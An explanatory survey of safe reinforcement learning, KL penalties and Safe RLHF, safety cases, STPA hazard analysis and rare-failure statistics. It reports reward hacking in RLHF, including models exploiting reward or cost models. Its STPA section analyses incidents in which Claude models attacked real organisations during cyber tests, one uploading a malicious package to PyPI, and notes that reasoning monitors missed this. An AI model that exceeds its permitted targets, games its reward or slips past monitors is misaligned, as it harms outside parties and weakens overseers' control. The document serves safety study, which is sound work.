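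In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and gets a reward, and the action influences which state comes next. Mathematicians call this setting a Markov decision process. The model's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, J(π).

A robot that earns rewards for reaching a target may learn to bump into things on the way. The designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each collision, but would have to guess the right size. In a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, the designer counts collisions as a separate cost and sets a limit d on the expected total, J_C(π):

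maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d).

Suppose one player chooses π to maximize L, and a second player then chooses λ to minimize it. If the expected cost exceeds d, the second player can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ, so the first player has to keep the cost within d. If the cost is below d, the second player's best choice is λ = 0, and only the reward counts. The first player's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost within d.

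A training program approximates this game in small steps. It improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, measures the cost again, and moves λ in the direction that lowers L. Since the slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J_C − d)).

For example, if the limit is 25 collisions per run, the step size K is 0.01 and λ is 0.5, then a robot that averages 35 collisions raises λ to 0.6. Each collision then reduces the reward by 0.6 units.

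### Oscillation and its cure

If the average then falls to 30 collisions, λ still rises, to 0.65. When the average reaches the limit of 25, λ stops rising but stays at its highest value, so the robot keeps learning to avoid collisions and the average drops well below the limit. λ falls only while the average is below the limit, and by the time λ is low, the average is climbing fast and overshoots again.

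Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of an integral controller, whose output is a running sum of past errors. A simplified version of their analysis shows the cause. Let x be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose that learning for reward pushes the cost up at a steady rate a, and the penalty pushes it down at rate bλ. Then

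dx/dt = a − bλ and dλ/dt = Kx, so d²x/dt² = −bKx.

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so the cost and λ oscillate forever, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues saw this lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. Real training often has some damping, so the oscillations can die out, but many of the policies along the way break the limit.

Their remedy was PID control, one of the most widely used techniques in control engineering. It adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral:

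λ = max(0, K_P · (J_C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · D).

Here I is the running sum of past errors, which the program keeps at or above zero, and D is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term adds a friction term, −bK_P · dx/dt, to the right-hand side of the spring equation. With K_P = 0.02 in the collision example, λ would be 0.80 at 35 collisions, 0.75 at 30 and 0.65 at 25, so it falls while the cost is still above the limit. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing quickly, even while the cost is below the limit.

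Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots are rewarded for reaching goals and must limit their contact with hazards. The proportional term damped the oscillations and kept rewards high. A larger K_I also removed the oscillations on its own, but it made λ jump between extremes and reduced the rewards. In all four environments they compared, the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of K_I, which made K_I easier to choose.

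*Saute RL* (2022), by contrast, reports no significant difference between the PID version and the plain one, even after considerable tuning. Its results also show that limiting the average cost can still leave some runs with much higher costs. In a task with a simulated car, the PID method had an average cost of 13.7 during training, but the worst 1 percent of runs had costs of 83 or more. The paper's own method, which is designed to limit the cost of nearly every run, reduced the average to 0.2, and at least 99 percent of runs had no cost, though the reward was slightly lower.

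### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs or small sets of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

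Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed what can happen. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. One continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward r:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

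Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. The average of ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over answers from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. At 10 nats, those answers are typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as under the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this form of penalty to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007.

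Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore let a feedback rule adjust β towards a target divergence:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

The target divergence for positive continuations was 10 nats. If the measured divergence is 15 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which the rule caps at 0.2. The penalty coefficient β then grows by 2 percent, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. At 9 nats the error is −0.1, and β shrinks by 1 percent. Since no update can raise β by more than 2 percent, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. If the rule updates β once per batch, that is quick enough for a run of about 1,950 batches.

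The researchers call this a proportional controller, but it resembles the integral rule for λ in that each update adds to the logarithm of β. β therefore reflects all past errors, not just the latest. For summarisation in the same paper, they used fixed penalties of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### What a small divergence leaves open

The penalty can keep text fluent even when the model is learning the wrong thing. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce only those, in natural language. The researchers suggested borrowing another engineering device, Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller stop a faulty training run.

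Even with correct code, the reward model can learn something its designers did not intend. In the summarising experiments, the model trained only on preferences copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of cases, perhaps because copied text is quick to check. A controller that holds the divergence exactly on target would not detect this problem.

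The penalty mathematically limits how far a model can move, but the limit is loose. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) considers the case where rewards are 0 or 1 and training reaches its exact optimum. In that case, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model, where β is the weight on the penalty. This factor is 2.7 when β = 1. However, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical β for tasks with checkable answers. The factor is then about 72 billion, so an answer that the starting model gave once in 72 billion tries could become routine.

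Raising the penalty strength β puts a tighter limit on how far the policy can move, but also holds back useful learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty controls the distance the policy moves and treats all directions alike. It proposes suppressing only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable. In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, this method produced better summaries than any penalty strength tested.

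### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University combined the two methods for language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For example, a detailed answer to the question of how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. When the questions were separate, the workers agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

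The helpfulness judgments trained a reward model. The harmlessness judgments trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin, and used a Lagrange multiplier to set the weight of harmlessness during training. A divergence penalty kept the language model near its starting point.

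"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. The share of its answers to test prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original in about 89 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 80 percent for harmlessness.

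These improvements are large, but they cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new human judgments and the later rounds added prompts from simulated attacks. The comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of the multiplier. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's judgments. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the ideal multiplier could do as well, so the practical advantage of Safe RLHF is that nobody has to search for that weight.

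The limit on average cost permits individual harmful answers. If 98 answers have a cost of −1 each and two have a cost of 40 each, the average is −0.18, and the model meets the limit. The costs are also estimates from a cost model, which misjudged whether an answer was safe about one time in seven in the second and third rounds. A language model can therefore meet the limit by writing harmful answers that the cost model mistakes for harmless ones.

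The same group later published a larger programme of safety data and training in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to models that process images. Its published rule for λ still accumulates past costs and has no proportional or derivative term, so it lacks the damping that Stooke and colleagues introduced. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes going back to a fixed penalty.

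*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes attempts to strengthen the guarantee. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. All three methods depend on a learned estimate of harm.

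### Training reports from 2025 and 2026

From early on, developers had a simple alternative to the feedback rule, a fixed penalty. OpenAI tried a range of penalty coefficients for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people rated the answers highest with a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.02, and that both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

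Recent training reports mostly describe a fixed penalty or none. The Polish model in *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) was trained with a coefficient of 0.001, and the Hebrew models in *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) with 0.01. DeepSeek varies the strength by subject, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in two stages. They used a penalty in the first to stabilise training and removed it in the second, where they thought it would restrict exploration.

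Others leave out the penalty altogether. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) notes that DAPO, a popular training recipe, drops it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this as common practice and reports no resulting instability or over-optimisation, although the model's divergence from its starting point grew steadily. Five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also had no penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted it because it requires keeping a copy of the original model, and the two models together did not fit into the memory of the two graphics processors available.

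This is probably largely because many of these runs now reward correct answers to mathematics problems or code that passes tests. They have no learned reward model to exploit, though a model can still find gaps in the tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses the divergence in another way, to pull one final model towards more than ten specialist models instead of holding it near its starting point.

Researchers still use the adaptive rule. *PoEM* (2026) adjusts the penalty towards a target divergence of 0.1 in its runs with learned reward models and uses fixed penalties elsewhere. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) proposes a new adaptive scheme. The fixed penalty has become part of deployed products, but there is no comparable evidence for the feedback controller that adjusts it.

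There is no public evidence that any major developer has trained a released model with a Lagrange multiplier. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3.2 for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, and scored general answers against criteria written for each prompt. Dai and colleagues released their data and code, so outsiders can try the method. Developers of closed models may use a multiplier or an adaptive penalty without saying so.

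## Safety cases and hazard analysis

A developer can train a model to avoid harm, filter its answers and test the result, and still not know whether the whole system is safe enough to release. Reliability engineers address this question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The evidence can include tests, proofs, staff training, maintenance plans and records of design decisions. Engineers find out what the argument has to cover through a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm.

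### Reactors, oil platforms and railways

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and regulations of 1992 required offshore operators to produce safety cases too. Rail companies had to do the same from 1994, when the government was breaking up British Rail.

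Under these rules, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it meets the goal. This suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written detailed rules. The usual British goal is a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so the operator must keep reducing the risk until the expense and effort of any further step would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

Engineers start a safety case during design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the danger, and that tests without a crash are only part of the evidence for that safety.

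### A small safety case for a chatbot

A company might want to show that its chatbot will not give a person with an undergraduate science degree serious help in making a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a similar threshold.

For a weak model, the company could argue that the model doesn't know enough to help. For a more capable one, the case has to rest on safeguards. The argument might be that a person can get help only by talking to the chatbot or by running a stolen copy of the model, and that the company has blocked both routes. That requires three supporting claims:

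| Claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Filters check every conversation | Configuration records, samples of logs | A route to the model that bypasses the filters |
| The filters stop dangerous requests, even disguised ones | Attacks by hired testers, rewards for outsiders who get through | A disguise that nobody has tried |
| Nobody can steal the model | Security audits, access records | An insider or a skilled intruder |

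All three claims have to hold. The first failed at Anthropic, although the second looks weakest, because testers can find a way through the filters but cannot show that none exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company revised its rating of this risk after finding the gap, but not above "low". Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap probably exposed the model to few would-be attackers. But an argument that all conversations pass through the filters is reliable only if the company keeps checking that they do.

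A safety case also needs to state the reasoning that connects its evidence to its claims. Engineers often draw this reasoning as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which separates goals, the strategies for meeting them and the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A low test score supports such a claim only if the test is no harder than a real attack and the testers elicited the model's full capabilities.

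### How STPA works

The best-known recent method of hazard analysis is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it with colleagues. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI and describes four steps.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or stolen data, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses under bad conditions.
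2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards, and feedback runs upwards.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe. A controller may give a command in the wrong situation, fail to give it when needed, give it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

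A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Each has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls, and a way of choosing commands based on those beliefs. In many of the scenarios in the last step, the process model is out of date, so the controller chooses a command that would have suited an earlier situation.

### Anthropic's test incidents as an example

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A fourth incident became known later. The company's accounts contain enough detail for a rough analysis using STPA.

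In the evaluations described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

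The main loss to prevent is damage to outside organisations or theft of their data. The hazard is that a model with instructions to attack, and without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, can reach machines outside the exercise. In the control structure, Anthropic and Irregular control the test environment and the model's instructions, and the model controls the tools it uses on other machines. Logs and transcripts carry feedback to the two companies. The third step then gives these unsafe commands:

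| Controller | Command | How it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The two companies | Start the test | They started it while the internet connection was open |
| Anthropic | Set limits in the prompt | The prompt did not say which machines Claude could attack |
| The two companies | Stop the test | Nobody stopped the runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours |
| Claude | Attack a machine | The machine belonged to a real organisation |
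| Claude | Stop attacking | One model stopped only after breaking in, and others carried on |

The fourth step is to look for causes, and one can be found in the process models. The staff believed that the environment was closed, and the prompt led Claude to believe it too. Because both beliefs came from the same misunderstanding, comparing them would not have revealed the error. Feedback could have corrected them, but nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs live.

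In the incident where the model's behaviour worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In a fuller analysis in September, Anthropic found that the model had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was permitted. The prompt therefore needed to specify what was off limits as well as describe the internet connection accurately.

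These causes lead to requirements to test the isolation before every run, name the permitted targets, and have a monitor that can stop the test. Anthropic adopted all three. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now also asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

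After adding a safeguard, analysts repeat the process, because the safeguard is a new controller that can also have an inaccurate model of the system. Repeating it would have been useful in the Mythos 5 case. In a trial, Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.

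This control structure is much easier to draw after the event. A sketch drawn afterwards cannot show whether analysts working in advance would have asked if the network was really closed.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that the US military introduced in the 1940s, engineers examine a system component by component. For each one, they list the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, and the existing means of detection. Many then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

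An engineer analyzing a test environment might list a firewall failure that lets traffic through, and score it 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which multiply to 144. A minor problem with scores of 4, 6 and 6 gets the same total, so the ranking can hide a rare disaster among common minor problems.

FMEA works well for pumps and valves, which wear out or jam. In the Mythos 5 incident, hardly anything broke in that way. The network carried traffic as somebody had configured it to. PyPI published a package that a user had uploaded. A security company's scanner installed the package because it routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Engineers could have entered "wrong network settings" in an FMEA table, but the method doesn't lead them to compare what the staff believed with what the model had been told.

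*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Students new to the methods applied them to systems such as train doors and anti-lock brakes. They found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. This is some evidence that STPA helps people find more requirements, but not that it reduces accidents.

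### An analysis of a neural flight controller

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, applied STPA to a planned type of flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation with another flown by a human pilot. They describe their study as the first to use STPA on a neural controller with a safety filter around it. The X-62A was one of two aircraft they considered.

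The hazard analysis covered five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission, and six hazards, such as flying too close to another aircraft. It also included 14 situations that could cause these hazards, such as losing satellite navigation or the safety pilot being distracted by the way the network flies. Most of the 14 situations are unrelated to the network's parameters.

Analyzing the control structure reveals problems that a study of the network alone would miss. The aircraft has three layers of protection: a filter meant to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area, a monitor that checks limits such as speed and load, and the safety pilot. These layers can interfere with one another even if each works on its own. If the filter commands an evasive turn that exceeds one of the monitor's limits, the monitor switches off both the network and the filter in the middle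 of the turn. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to stay within the monitor's limits.

The flight test was hypothetical, so the study produced requirements but no evidence that they prevent accidents. STPA is also labour-intensive and needs experts, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which says it is mainly used in fields like aviation and proposes that language models do some of the work. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer uses STPA routinely. In machine learning safety, it remains mostly at the lowest level of use, published only.

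### Which documents are safety cases

The most complete safety cases for learned systems are probably those for self-driving vehicles. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, calls for a safety case that covers the vehicle, its software, its operation and its maintenance. It lists topics the case must address but sets no maximum accident rate.

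Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the framework of claims behind its safety case, and Waymo has described its approach, but outsiders cannot read either company's complete case with its evidence. In April 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed its case for driverless trips between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although it said this was not necessary for safety.

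Most safety documents for frontier models only resemble safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have written sketches and templates, including one arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. These show how such an argument could be structured, but do not establish that any particular product is safe.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. In it, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, give the safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those are central parts of a safety case, but the company does not need the office's approval before it releases the model.

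Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public examples. The company began with a pilot in October 2025, as practice for an "affirmative case" that its policy then required for more capable models. Anthropic said the case would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and show how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The policy now requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the possible routes to catastrophe, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

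The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which runs to 186 pages, organises its section on misalignment around eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and lists limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is recognisably the structure of a safety case, and company policy requires the report, so something like a safety case has reached the highest level of use.

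Two differences from nuclear or offshore practice remain. First, the argument mostly concerns finished models. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases in general for this, and would begin with decisions such as which texts on dangerous chemistry to leave out of the training data. Second, and more importantly, the developer judges its own case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

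A developer may also release a model even if its safety case is unconvincing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, its policy has recommended that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow this recommendation alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

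### Confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case involves the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In his 2009 official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that about 40 percent of the hazards in the aircraft's recent safety case were still open and another 30 percent were unclassified. Nobody had caught this, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

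Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather they try to show that the system is unsafe, which is where STPA starts. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" for similar reasons, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

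Anthropic's first risk report may be an example from AI. It argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found several problems with the survey. Its introduction described it as a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest estimate an employee could choose was "less than 50 percent", which is far from "very low". The company followed up only with the five employees whose first answers implied more risk, though METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard.

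METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably right, but the published argument did not establish it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that such documents are safety cases done badly. They call the result "paper safety", in which the case serves only to approve a decision already made. They recommend collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They give the same answer to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. But the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to follow established practice, so intending to use a good method offers little protection.

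Outside review offers more, as the criticism of the survey shows, provided the reviewer is free to publish it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the first report. It could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal version of the August edition. It did not use the veto either time.

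METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review of the August edition, had better terms. It drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether that affected the findings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy requires a full, published outside review if a report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the report leaves out information that readers would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can also require an outside review of any report, but that review may stay private.

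### Thin evidence and missing failure data

Even in older industries, few studies have tested whether safety cases prevent accidents. After Piper Alpha, offshore operators also changed their equipment, training and management, so a fall in accidents would not show what the safety cases contributed. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a case in Goal Structuring Notation, but that figure doesn't show whether the cases helped. No one has measured a benefit for AI yet either, although the risk reports have disclosed problems such as the missing filters.

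A nuclear engineer can support a safety claim with decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but frontier developers replace their models every few months, and a model's failures depend on what people ask it to do. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on how often a failure occurs in conditions like those tested, but they can't identify conditions that nobody thought to test.

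The engineers who wrote the first nuclear safety cases also had little operating history to draw on, but they could calculate from physics how an overheating reactor would behave. No comparable theory exists for a large neural network. Frontier developers do have the advantage of being able to record and search nearly everything their models do. After the incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Such records could become the failure data that AI safety cases lack, but they come from models that the company is already replacing.

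## Estimating rare failures from tests

Many safety cases rely on a test record, such as 3,000 failed attempts to make a model misbehave. Reliability engineers have standard ways to calculate how much such a record proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every use, and the tests are independent of one another. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

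(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 3,000 tests in a row, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of series of 3,000 tests.

If a chatbot answers a million questions a day and fails on 1 in 1,000, it gives 1,000 bad answers daily. To show that it gives at most one a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

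*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that an estimate of a language model's failure rate has to allow for errors by the person or program judging the answers, unlike an estimate of how often a coin lands heads, where anyone can see the result.

### Aircraft software and cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure could kill people, with targets as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

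Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. If engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate and then see t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Software that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for the next thousand without failing, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance for the next million. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as proofs or knowledge of how the software works. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, while acknowledging that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

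In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND found that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers in the US, where there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

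### Waymo's crash record

Waymo overcame much of this limit by carrying passengers. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city, which added far more miles than a test fleet could. It also compares injuries as well as deaths, and because reported injuries are about 70 times as common, a few million miles can be informative.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The human crash rates it uses for comparison come from police reports and state mileage data, matched to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury (confidence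 interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98 percent). Crashes with a suspected serious injury were also significantly rarer overall, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

The peer-reviewed study is Waymo's own, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes over about 50 million miles. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher.

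The main difficulty is counting comparable crashes. Companies had to report crashes as minor as a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. The IIHS researchers judged, case by case, which driverless-car crashes a person would have reported to the police, and kept 22 percent of the 736. A stricter or looser judgment would change the result. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

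Critics object to the human benchmark too. Streetsblog (2026) calls it "way too low", since it includes drunk and drowsy drivers. Older cars without modern driver assistance also make the average worse, but this seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped, so the results may not carry over to other places.

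Deaths remain much harder to assess. Waymo had driven about 271 million miles by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. At the national average death rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo also drove these miles after it had put the cars on the road without drivers, so the results could not have informed that decision.

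### Forecasting from near misses

A clean test record doesn't show whether a model nearly failed or never came close. Extreme value theory uses the near misses to estimate how likely rare failures are. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Someone who knows the pattern can extend it beyond the highest value observed.

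Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, each query x has some probability p(x) of producing a harmful answer, even if it usually produces a refusal. They convert this probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In one of the three patterns, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, ln S is close to a straight line, aψ + b, at the high end. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n should exceed is then

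Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

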